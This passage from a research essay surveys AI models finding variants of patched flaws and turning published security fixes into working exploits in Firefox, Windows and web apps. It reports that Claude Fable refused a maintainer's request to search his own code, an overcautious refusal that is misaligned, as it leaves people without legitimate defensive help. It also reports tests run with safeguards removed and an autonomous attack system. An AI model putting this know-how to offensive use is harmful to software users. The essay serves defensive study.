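If that is right, a model's chance of completing a fix depends heavily on whether the rule is visible in the report or in similar code. A harder access-control test would withhold the description of one affected operation and check whether the model still protects that operation.

People still have to catch partial fixes, and Anthropic advised 1Password to keep experts as the final reviewers. It also recommended checking patches by running the program instead of just reading the code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, give some reason to run the program. They asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written patches that had all passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants preferred patches with clear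 explanations of how they removed the vulnerability. Some also changed their choice when the researchers falsely told them that a human had written the other patch. A clear explanation helps a reviewer, but it can describe how a patch blocks one path and omit the others.

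## Finding unfixed relatives of a known flaw: Big Sleep and Claude

The flaws that a fix leaves behind are often in code the fix didn't change. An AI agent can look for them by reading a past change, working out what was wrong with the old code, and searching the current version for the same weakness. This is variant analysis without KNighter's step of writing a detector. In 2024, Google reported a previously unknown vulnerability found this way, and Anthropic reported another in February 2026. Google's researchers gave their agent past changes to start from, whereas Anthropic's model looked through the project's history without being told to.

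### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep is a vulnerability-hunting agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero. In 2024 its developers tried it on SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Team Atlanta had recently found a less serious bug there during a US government contest for automated security systems.

Google Project Zero gave two reasons for starting from past changes. One was that attackers kept using variants of flaws that developers had already patched. This suggested that fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it crash) was missing these variants, and that attackers found it worthwhile to look for them by hand. The other was that a past fix makes the search less open-ended. It lets a model start from a definite theory, "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere", instead of having to choose among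 many places and kinds of mistake.

It is hard to say how often that theory is true. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability. That figure probably excludes similar mistakes elsewhere in the same program, which variant analysis also looks for.

The researchers collected recent SQLite commits and discarded trivial and documentation-only changes. They did not restrict the set to security fixes. They gave the agent a commit's message and diff and asked it to review the current code for related problems that might remain.

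The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now long out of date. It started from a large commit that changed how SQLite handles the search conditions in certain queries. The agent concluded that the old code had probably matched some of these conditions incorrectly, which could make queries slow or return wrong results. The researchers thought this was reasonable. The agent then guessed that any vulnerability would most likely be in the functions the commit had changed.

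To check its guess, the agent tried to adapt a test that came with the commit. The test needed an extension that was missing from this copy of SQLite, so the agent rewrote it to use a built-in feature. After more steps the program crashed, but the fault was in a different function. That function read a field that normally holds a column number but can hold a special value instead, and it treated the special value as a column number.

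The crash came from an assertion, a line developers add to stop the program if something that must be true at that point isn't. Released versions of SQLite leave assertions out, so the same mistake there would overwrite neighbouring memory, which the researchers thought an attacker could probably exploit. They reported the flaw in early October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release.

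Years of fuzzing had missed this flaw in SQLite because one existing set-up left out the affected feature and another tested an older version of the code. The researchers then tried to find the flaw with a fuzzer themselves and had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time, though they admitted that their fuzzer was poorly suited to a program that takes written queries. They still thought that a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. They were judging the agents of 2024, and today's models are far stronger. The researchers also did not report how many commits the agent had worked through without finding anything, so this success is weak evidence of how productive the method was.

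### Claude and GhostScript

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files.

The researchers gave Claude a simulated computer with the latest versions of the projects, ordinary programming utilities, and tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. They provided no instructions for using the tools and no specialised software to guide the search. According to Fortune (2026), they asked Claude to find security flaws and let it choose the method.

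Claude fuzzed GhostScript and then analysed its code directly, but found nothing significant. It then read the commit history and found a commit that added a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory reserved for it. According to Cyber Security News, Claude reasoned that the code had been vulnerable before this commit. It then looked at other places that called the same function and found one without the check. It built a file that made GhostScript crash, which showed that the missing check mattered.

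Claude reviewed the crashes from all the projects, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic then had human security researchers validate each vulnerability. They also wrote the patches for the early findings by hand.

Anthropic described the GhostScript flaw as patched, but the fix was only in the public code and not yet in any release. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message sent to a security mailing list two weeks later, Malcolm (2026) identified what appeared to be the fix. The commit referred to a private bug report, the flaw didn't appear to have a CVE number, and the latest GhostScript release dated from September 2025. Malcolm wondered whether the flaw had no CVE number because the maintainers considered it less important than Anthropic did, but had no evidence either way. Users who waited for official releases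 therefore still had the flaw after the fix and an account of how Claude found it were public.

### How much intent the agents inferred

These flaws were previously unknown, so neither agent could have copied an earlier fix from the history, as the agent did in the case Le and colleagues describe. But an agent can discover a new flaw without understanding what the author of an old commit wanted.

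The SQLite case is weak evidence of such understanding. Google itself describes the flaw as only loosely related to the starting commit. The faulty function broke the intended rule that any code reading the field must allow for the special value, but the agent's initial account of the commit was about how SQLite matched up search conditions. The agent was vague about what it was trying to trigger during the search and explained the problem clearly only after the program had crashed. By then, the failed assertion had identified the faulty line and the condition that the developers expected to hold there. Working out the cause from a crash is useful, but it isn't inference from history.

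The commit did give the agent a place to start. Past commits helped HAFixAgent in much the same way, mostly by pointing it to the right function. Google Project Zero notes that for human researchers, too, understanding one bug in a program often leads to others. A commit with no bug behind it might have worked equally well if it had sent the agent to the same area. Gemini's existing knowledge also helped. The researchers remarked that the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did, and it often went straight to the feature that turned out to contain the flaw.

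The GhostScript case fits the claim better because Claude's explanation came before the crash. Claude worked out that the commit's immediate purpose was to prevent access outside the reserved memory. It inferred that other calls to the same function needed the same check, and correctly predicted that a call without it would be vulnerable. An explanation that leads to a correct prediction is much better evidence than one produced after the fact.

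Even so, the inference may have been quite shallow. A newly added bounds check shows its author's purpose about as clearly as anything in a diff can, and the commit message may have stated it as well. Claude could then have succeeded by listing the other places that call the same function and reporting any that lack the check. Security researchers do this routinely, and Claude's training data probably includes many accounts of it.

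That procedure would go wrong in the booking program. Applied to the March commit, it would flag every other place that reads a date without first requiring ten characters. A maintainer who followed the advice would spread a check that the developers withdrew in April. A model that understood the check's purpose would instead look for places where a blank date causes a crash. In GhostScript, copying the check and understanding its purpose lead to the same answer, so the result doesn't show which one the model did.

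A harder test would include calls that lack the check but don't need it, for example because earlier code already limits the size of the data. A model that only compares calls would report these as flaws, but one that accounts for the check's purpose should not. Most of KNighter's false alarms came from mistakes of this kind.

How Anthropic confirmed its findings also limits what they can show about intent. The researchers concentrated on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate through a crash or a warning from a tool that monitors memory use. No developer wants a PDF program to corrupt its own memory, so the researchers could call this a flaw without knowing what GhostScript's developers in particular intended. Intent matters more for logic errors, where the program keeps running but does something its developers didn't want. Whether "tomorrow" should crash the booking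 program is also a question about intent, which a search confined to memory corruption would never address.

GhostScript is also a selected example, one of three that Carlini and colleagues described in detail from more than 500 vulnerabilities. They don't report that Claude used version history to find the other two. Claude found one, in a program for smart cards, by searching for functions that programmers often misuse. It found the other, in a library for GIF images, by recognising that compressed data can occasionally be larger than the original. The researchers list studying past fixes among Claude's methods, but they don't say how many of the vulnerabilities it led to, or how often Claude read a project's history and found nothing.

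### Searching with and without past fixes

Comparing searches with and without past fixes would show how much the fixes contribute. IBM's *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to such a comparison in 2026. It describes BugStone-E2E, which turns 2,710 security fixes from many open-source projects into 1,033 written rules. Each rule names the functions to look for, describes the faulty and corrected code, and lists what to verify. An ordinary program finds every place in a project where a rule might apply. A model then judges these places in small batches, looking only for the fault the rule describes.

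The researchers tested BugStone-E2E on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. wolfSSL's developers later disclosed 64 vulnerabilities that could be located in this version, and the researchers counted how many of them each system had pointed to. The three comparison systems are general AI security scanners without BugStone-E2E's rules.

| System | Model | Later-disclosed flaws found, out of 64 |
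|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | GPT-5 mini | 33 |
| OpenAI's Codex security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's reference scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |

BugStone-E2E found the most flaws while using the weakest model in the table. This is encouraging for the use of past fixes, but the systems differ in much more than their access to rules. BugStone-E2E prompts the model with thousands of small, specific questions, which might help even if the rules came from a textbook. It also had more chances to be right because it reported more suspected flaws. Its runs with two models produced 103 and 70 reports, compared with 52 from the Codex scanner and no more than 26 from either of the others. A report counted as a hit if it named the correct function, even if it misidentified the cause. A fair test of past fixes would also have to ensure that none of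 the 64 fixes had contributed to the rules, which draw on vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026.

A search based on past fixes can overlook some flaws. None of the systems found a wolfSSL flaw that involved reusing a number that must be different for every encrypted message. Each of BugStone-E2E's rules concerns the use of a function at one place in the code, and none covered a requirement that spans a series of messages. The general scanners together found eight flaws that BugStone-E2E missed with both of its models, so a maintainer would do better to combine the approaches than to choose one.

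Gaps in the rules mattered more on Pillow, a Python library for images. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version that the researchers scanned, but only five of the affected places reached the model. The system missed eight of the others because it had no rule for their type of weakness, so better judgement by the model could not have recovered them.

Wu and colleagues also scanned the same version of Pillow ten times with identical settings. Together, the scans flagged 243 places, but only 56 were flagged every time. If searches by other agents vary as much, a second attempt might not repeat a success like the one in GhostScript. In the same test, OpenAI's scanner repeated its findings even less consistently.

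*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies relatives of known flaws across separate projects. Its system, InfraScope, starts from a published vulnerability in one program for building or running AI models and looks for the same weakness in similar programs. In one example, two training programs both load a file chosen by the user without making sure it is safe. One does so through ordinary function calls, and the other through a separately launched command. A tool that only traces function calls could miss the connection, because the two programs break the same safety rule but share very little code.

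The researchers started from eight known flaws and searched 20 projects. InfraScope reported 24 real flaws and 7 false ones. Claude Code, given the same eight flaws, reported 25 real flaws and 39 false ones, and it processed more than seven times as much text. InfraScope's main advantage is therefore fewer false reports for people to check. It missed 45 flaws that the researchers identified by pooling the results of all the tools. Every search in the study started from a known flaw, so the results don't measure how much having one helped.

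*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) tested an agent in a controlled comparison on a related task, which is to start from a fix and find the earlier commit that caused the bug. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. The agent scored 0.81 when it had both the fix's message and its diff, and 0.48 when it had neither. Standard SZZ, which addresses the same task, scored 0.56. With either the message or the diff alone, the agent still beat the best earlier system, so the two seem to contain much of the same useful information.

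This is good evidence that an agent can use a fix, but tracing a known bug to its origin is easier to define than finding an unknown one. The fix describes the bug whose origin the agent has to find, so withholding it leaves much of the task unspecified. In variant analysis, an agent without a past fix can still search the whole project, as Claude did with GhostScript before it turned to the version history.

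For variant analysis, researchers could give the same model the same old version of a project and the same number of attempts, and vary only the starting material. Some runs would get no history, some past security fixes, and some unrelated commits from the same project. The SQLite case is the reason to include unrelated commits. If those runs did as well as the runs with security fixes, the benefit would come from sending the model to different parts of the code, not from anything it learned about earlier mistakes.

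### Later results and wider use

Big Sleep's later results are more impressive than its first, but Google has published much less about how it got them. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence group had identified a critical SQLite vulnerability known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google described this as the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to give details, so outsiders can't tell whether past commits helped. Expert Insights' *Google AI Agent Identifies Vulnerabilities In Apple's Safari WebKit* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Big Sleep had found 20 previously unknown flaws in its first year, and also reports five in the engine behind Apple's Safari browser.

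Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that Big Sleep and another security agent, CodeMender, now check new changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026 these checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, including a critical one, out of released versions. The agents check whether a commit introduces new flaws, whereas in the SQLite experiment Big Sleep used a commit as a clue to flaws elsewhere.

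A separate Gemini-based system for Chrome has a knowledge base that contains all of Chrome's previously identified CVEs and the browser's entire Git history. The system's best-known discovery, a flaw that had survived for more than 13 years and could have let a malicious page read local files, seems to predate the knowledge base. Google doesn't say how many flaws the history has helped to find. It says fuzzing remains especially effective for bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code. A single past fix would probably be a poor guide to such bugs.

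Attackers can run the same kind of search. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with new monitoring that checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and warned that blocking suspicious requests would also hinder some legitimate research. Such monitoring doesn't help with models people run on their own computers. Lbath and colleagues found that openly downloadable models could find and confirm vulnerabilities without human help within months of the leading closed models doing so.

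Maintainers may also have less time than usual. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give its maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, on the assumption that nobody else will probably find it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. The rate is probably higher for unfixed relatives of a flaw whose fix has been published, because the fix gives everyone searching the same clue.

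## From published fix to working attack: the Firefox and Windows experiments

A published fix can help people find similar flaws that haven't been fixed, but it points much more directly to the flaw it repairs. In 2026, Anthropic and the research organisation Epoch AI measured how well AI models can work back from a fix to an attack, and Google reported finding attackers who had automated the process.

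### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A security fix changes how a program behaves in the cases where the old version was unsafe. Anyone with both versions can compare them, find what changed and look for an input that the two versions treat differently. Security researchers call this patch diffing. In the booking program, the May commit's check for empty text implies that the old version let empty text through, and trying it once on an old copy shows that the program crashes. In a large program, patch diffing can narrow the search from millions of lines to a few, and by changing those lines the developers have in effect confirmed that something was wrong with them.

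Patch diffing also works when the source code is secret. Anyone who receives the update can compare its compiled code, the form that a computer runs, with that of the old version. Compiled code lacks most of the names and structure that make source code readable, so the comparison takes more skill.

Until recently, turning a published fix into a working attack was slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. It also mentions WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. But WannaCry is a poor measure of how long patch diffing takes, because its makers reused an attack that was older than the fix and had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

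### Anthropic's test on 18 Firefox fixes

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic chose 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes in its public code before it releases the version that contains them. The median wait for these 18 was 19 days, during which even users who installed every update immediately had the flaw. The researchers still consider Firefox close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and Mozilla can release an urgent fix early.

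For each fix, a model received the diff, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and runnable copies of the component from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the regression test that came with the fix, because such tests often contain an input that triggers the flaw. They also withheld the security advisory, the example the flaw's discoverer had sent to Mozilla, and the restricted bug report. The models were therefore told that each change was a security fix and how serious the flaw was, but they had to work out what was wrong with the old code.

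The models first had to trigger the flaw by writing an input that crashed the old version but not the fixed one. This tests understanding better than a written explanation does, because a plausible but mistaken account of the flaw would seldom lead to such an input. Xiao and colleagues take such a crash as confirmation that the model found the intended flaw. It is good evidence, but the two versions came from successive releases that differ in much more than one fix, and 15 of the 18 fixes belonged to the same release, so a model could have passed by accidentally triggering a neighbouring flaw.

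Six Claude models had three attempts at each flaw. Opus 4.5 triggered two of the 18 and Opus 4.8 triggered 11. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered 14. Its quickest success took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes, though the last took about three hours. (These times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw.)

The researchers then gave three of the models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of them, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 did so on only one. An attacker needs only one success in 50, but a model that succeeds every time costs less to use, and its successes are less likely to be luck.

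In the last stage, the models tried to turn the inputs that triggered flaws into exploits, which are attacks that gain something from a flaw. An exploit counted if it read a secret from a file that the component's built-in restrictions should have blocked it from reading, and if it again worked only on the old version. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two flaws, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other models none. If Mythos Preview had started on the first flaw it exploited as soon as Mozilla published the fix, it would have had a working exploit about 18 days before users could get the update.

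These exploits worked against the component running on its own. A real attack would also have to defeat the protections that the complete browser places around it. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards that normally limit what Anthropic's public models will do, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

The study has no runs in which the models received the two versions without the diff, so it can't show how much the fixes contributed. Claude has found flaws in other programs without starting from a fix, but twelve minutes would be remarkably quick for finding one in a large browser component from scratch, so the diff almost certainly helped a great deal.

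### Windows, without the source code

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the researchers used Windows to test whether keeping source code secret protects against patch diffing. They selected 21 Windows kernel flaws that became public in January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. Each flaw could let a user with few rights take full control of the computer.

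The models received the compiled program from before and after each fix, an automatic reconstruction of the old source code, and a list of the differences between the two versions. They also received Microsoft's public advisory, which gives the type of flaw and its severity. An attacker would have had all this on the day of the update, so the test is realistic in that respect. But the advisory gave the models part of what they had to infer in the Firefox test, so the Windows results are weaker evidence that models can infer a flaw from the change itself.

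The standard for success was somewhat stricter than for Firefox. The researchers repeated each successful run on a fresh copy of Windows, and an AI grader checked for cheating and for exploits that used some other flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and used eight to take full control of the computer. The table compares it with Opus 4.8, the best of the other models on both sets of flaws.

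| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |

Xiao and colleagues also give Windows figures for two weaker models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which each triggered 13 of the flaws and exploited none. Keeping the source code secret evidently did little to stop models from finding the flaw behind a fix, at least when an advisory described the type of flaw.

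Mythos Preview's first Windows result took 31 minutes and was only a crash, though Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* calls it a "proof-of-concept exploit". The slowest of the eight full exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to the same article. Xiao and colleagues compare such times with the schedule of a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, which takes about seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices. On that schedule, an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could have the exploits before most of those devices had the update.

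Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to adjust its ratings, which assume human attackers. The full exploit supports that suggestion better than the 13 crashes do, since a flaw can be easy to trigger and still be little use to an attacker.

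### Epoch AI's test of a model anyone can download

Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, so at first few attackers could have used a model that strong. This changed in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In another Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM 5.3's ability to build complete exploits as similar to that of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

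*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3 on the complete Firefox browser. The researchers imitated an attacker with little skill or money and gave the model only information that was public on the day each version came out. The model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

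The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each exploit, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Six versions appeared in about 40 days, so each was current for roughly a week. An attacker who began on the day of release could have had several days to use the exploit before the next version appeared.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but that covers only running a system that already worked. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, much of it on preliminary testing and on building a realistic environment without internet access. A real attacker might not need such an environment, since its purpose was presumably to keep later information from the model, but would still have to pay for some trial and error. A first attack would probably cost well over $1,000 and well under $100,000.

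The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on that attempt too. Ament and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. Still, Chrome's fixes are also public, so the failure shows that having public fixes and a capable model doesn't guarantee a working attack.

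None of the companies that provided access to GLM 5.3 blocked the work, and the model didn't refuse it. Ament and colleagues say their actions looked the same as a real attacker's, apart from how they presented the task.

#### Picking out the security fixes

The most interesting part of Epoch AI's test for intent inference came before any attack, when GLM 5.3 had to find the security fixes among all the changes that Mozilla had published but not yet released. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, gave their models fixes that they already knew to be security fixes. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), KIberblick's German article about Epoch AI's full report, explains that Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw. GLM 5.3 identified the relevant changes anyway and chose which flaws to use.

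The commit message here was deliberately uninformative, so the model had to infer the purpose mainly from the code. A change that adds a safety check can look like a security fix whatever its author calls it. In most other tests of intent inference on commits, the message often states the purpose and the model only has to restate it.

The result doesn't show how accurately GLM 5.3 sorts commits. The model could have missed most of the security fixes and spent hours on harmless changes, and still have succeeded by finding one useful flaw per version. Neither Ament and colleagues nor KIberblick reports how many fixes it missed or how many ordinary changes it misjudged. An attacker could do without those figures, but they would be necessary for a maintainer who wanted a model to identify every security fix in a project's history.

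#### The flaw that no fix revealed

On the most recent Firefox versions, every successful attack combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. The first gave the model limited control inside the browser, and the second let it reach the visitor's files.

Accounts differ on how many versions the model found and used the unpublished flaw in. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a news item on a Russian Linux site, reports that the model did so in every case. Ament and colleagues mention the flaw only for the most recent versions, as does KIberblick. Epoch AI's own account is the better guide, but it doesn't specify which versions those are, so it is unclear how many of the six attacks relied on published fixes alone.

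The unpublished flaw was a zero-day, and no account suggests that GLM 5.3 inferred it from Firefox's history. Those attacks therefore measure both the ability to work back from a fix and the ability to find a new flaw. Shorter patch gaps would limit only the use of the first ability.

According to KIberblick, the model rediscovered the flaw on its own in every attempt that needed it. Other people running the same model would probably have found it too. The low estimate of how often people rediscover privately held zero-days may therefore be too low for flaws that a widely available model can find. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but it is not known whether such attacks would still work on the new version.

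### Understanding a fix and exploiting a flaw

Anthropic's results roughly separate understanding a fix from exploiting the flaw behind it. Across Firefox and Windows, Opus 4.8 triggered 26 of the 39 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 32, so Opus 4.8 could usually work out enough from a fix to find the flaw. But it exploited only two of the 39, compared with Mythos Preview's 16. Most of the stronger model's lead came from exploitation, which depends on knowing how a program uses memory and how its protections work, and very little on what the developers had in mind.

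The costs also suggest that finding out what a fix repaired is now the cheap part of an attack, if these experiments were typical. Triggering 18 Windows flaws with Mythos Preview cost about $2,200, or some $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each.

Triggering a flaw is an imperfect measure of understanding it. A model may work out what was wrong with the old code but fail to find an input that reaches the flaw. It may also try inputs that exercise code near the changed lines until something crashes, and understand the flaw only afterwards, much as Big Sleep did with SQLite. Researchers could also ask the models to predict, before running anything, which inputs the old version would mishandle, and then check the predictions on both versions.

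Attackers also need to infer less than maintainers do. An attacker only has to know that a blank date crashes an old copy of the booking program. A maintainer repairing it also has to know that "2024-3-9" must keep working, and should find out what the developer wanted to happen with "tomorrow". A patch that rejects valid input is a bad repair, as in 1Password's FLAWED study, but misunderstanding which inputs are valid wouldn't hinder an attacker, who needs only one input that the old version mishandles.

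An attacker often needs to know only the immediate purpose of a fix, unless they are looking for flaws it left behind.

This doesn't mean attackers have the easier job overall. They still have to exploit the flaw, and as Xiao and colleagues point out, a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The Firefox and Windows experiments didn't test those last three tasks. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders on balance.

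### Evidence from real attacks

In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers were doing something similar outside the laboratory. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the report's main finding, a system called exploit_agent that investigators discovered on a server its operator had left exposed. The system used several AI models to compare popular web applications before and after each announced fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person's approval.

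The same server held data taken from victims. Information about them suggests that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google attributes the system to Russian speakers. Riley mentions a Russian comment in one of the system's files, which is some evidence of the operator's language but not of who the operator worked for.

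Google's account shows that someone built a system to turn fixes into attacks and used it against real targets. Two months earlier, the same group had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack systems in use. The difference between the two reports may partly reflect what Google could see, since it found this system on a badly protected server. More careful operators could have been doing the same thing earlier without anyone noticing.

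It is much less clear how well the system worked. Riley doesn't say how many exploits succeeded or how often the models correctly identified what a fix had repaired. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from attacks unrelated to fixes. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on the same day, promotes a product for defending against autonomous attacks. Independent figures on the system's success would be valuable, though Google's interest is no reason to doubt that the system existed.

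Such a system could be useful to an attacker even if it often misread the fixes. A wrong guess leads to a failed attack, which matters little to the operator if no person has to spend time on it. Web applications may also be easier targets than browsers. A flaw in a web application is often a missing check on what a user may do, and someone who understands the fix may need to work out little else to exploit the flaw. The large gap that Xiao and colleagues measured between triggering a flaw and exploiting it could be much smaller for web applications.

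However, failed attempts leave traces. Google found that autonomous attack tools give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect. This helps organisations that monitor their systems closely, but many operators of small websites don't.

Google expects attackers to find it more efficient to use AI models on N-days than to hunt for zero-days, because finding a patched flaw means searching a limited amount of material. Google's researchers had given a similar reason for starting Big Sleep from past changes. But an attacker who targets the fixed flaw itself doesn't need a similar mistake to remain somewhere in the code.

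Riley also describes a case in which attacks quickly followed disclosure. In late August 2026, attackers had used two flaws in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used AI models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign began, which eventually hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, the company tracking it, believes those attackers used AI models too. The case shows how fast attackers can now move, but not that they worked from the fix, because a public disclosure can contain much more than a diff and the earlier attacks may also have left clues.

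The broader statistics have the same limitation. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. To learn how much of that change comes from reading fixes, investigators would have to determine, for each exploit, what information the attackers had when they wrote it. They could do this for exploit_agent only because its operator had left the system where others could find it.

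## What maintainers should publish, and when: the cohttp fix

If attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs within hours, maintainers have to decide how much to make public before users can install the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, faced this decision in August 2026 with cohttp, a web library he maintains for the programming language OCaml.

### The report, the hint and the probes

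The flaw in cohttp was a path traversal, which let a visitor retrieve files from outside the folder a web server shares. Sapphire Livingstone found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable and reported it privately. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened next.

Before studying the proposed fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked Fable to look for problems of this general kind in the affected code. Fable refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the search and found several related issues. Madhavapeddy's agent also took less than a minute to write a working exploit for a server on his own machine. He concluded that anyone who knew roughly what the bug was about could have exploited it well before the fix was public.

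He then quietly opened a pull request with the fix so that other developers could review it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried to exploit this kind of flaw. According to the official OCaml advisory, *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the report arrived on 11 August, the fix became public on 14 August, and the release containing it came out on 20 August. Anyone watching the project could therefore see the fix six days before most users could install it.

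The hint was somewhat more than a "rumour", since Madhavapeddy knew both the type of flaw and which code to search. He cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. Those descriptions contained more than a rumour would, but current models are much stronger than GPT-4. Repeating the cohttp search with the same agent but no hint would show how much the hint contributed.

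The agent didn't need a diff or a commit message to find the problem. Working out the purpose of a fix is only one of an attacker's shortcuts, and hiding the fix doesn't block the others.

### What the ten minutes prove

Madhavapeddy takes the probes as a sign that automated systems are watching public repositories. This is plausible, since Google found a system that turned announced fixes into attacks without waiting for a person. But coincidence is harder to rule out than it seems, because scanners try common kinds of flaws on every website they can find. *Site Observatory* (parallax-agent, 2026), an automated traffic report for one personal website, recorded an average of 329 scanner requests a day, or more than two every ten minutes, over a week in August.

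Most of those requests were probably probes for something else. Still, path traversal is an old type of flaw, and people running scanners had a recent reason to look for it, since JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-612* (2026) had disclosed a similar flaw in a Julia web library in June. Madhavapeddy says the probes matched the exact pattern of the cohttp bug, which makes coincidence less likely, though how much less depends on how often the same requests had reached his site in the weeks before.

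Even if the fix did prompt the probes, they don't show that an AI model wrote them. A probe also isn't the same as a break-in. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP during one week in October, but only two confirmed successes against the company's deliberately vulnerable machines.

Other attackers have been slower. Madhavapeddy mentions that attackers first tried to exploit flaws in the programs marimo and Langflow 9 and 20 hours after disclosure, respectively. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* dates the first exploit for a flaw in Vite, a tool for building websites, to five days after the November patch.

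Madhavapeddy also cites an industry estimate that attackers now exploit a flaw seven days before its patch on average, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018–19. This is alarming, but it is poor evidence that attackers are reading fixes, because the negative average mostly reflects zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists.

For a project that needs six days to release a fix, it makes little practical difference whether attackers need ten minutes or twenty hours.

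### Keeping the fix private

The traditional way to protect users is an embargo. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, and everyone who knows keeps it secret until a fixed version is available. An embargo on the cohttp fix would have kept the diff from attackers for those six days.

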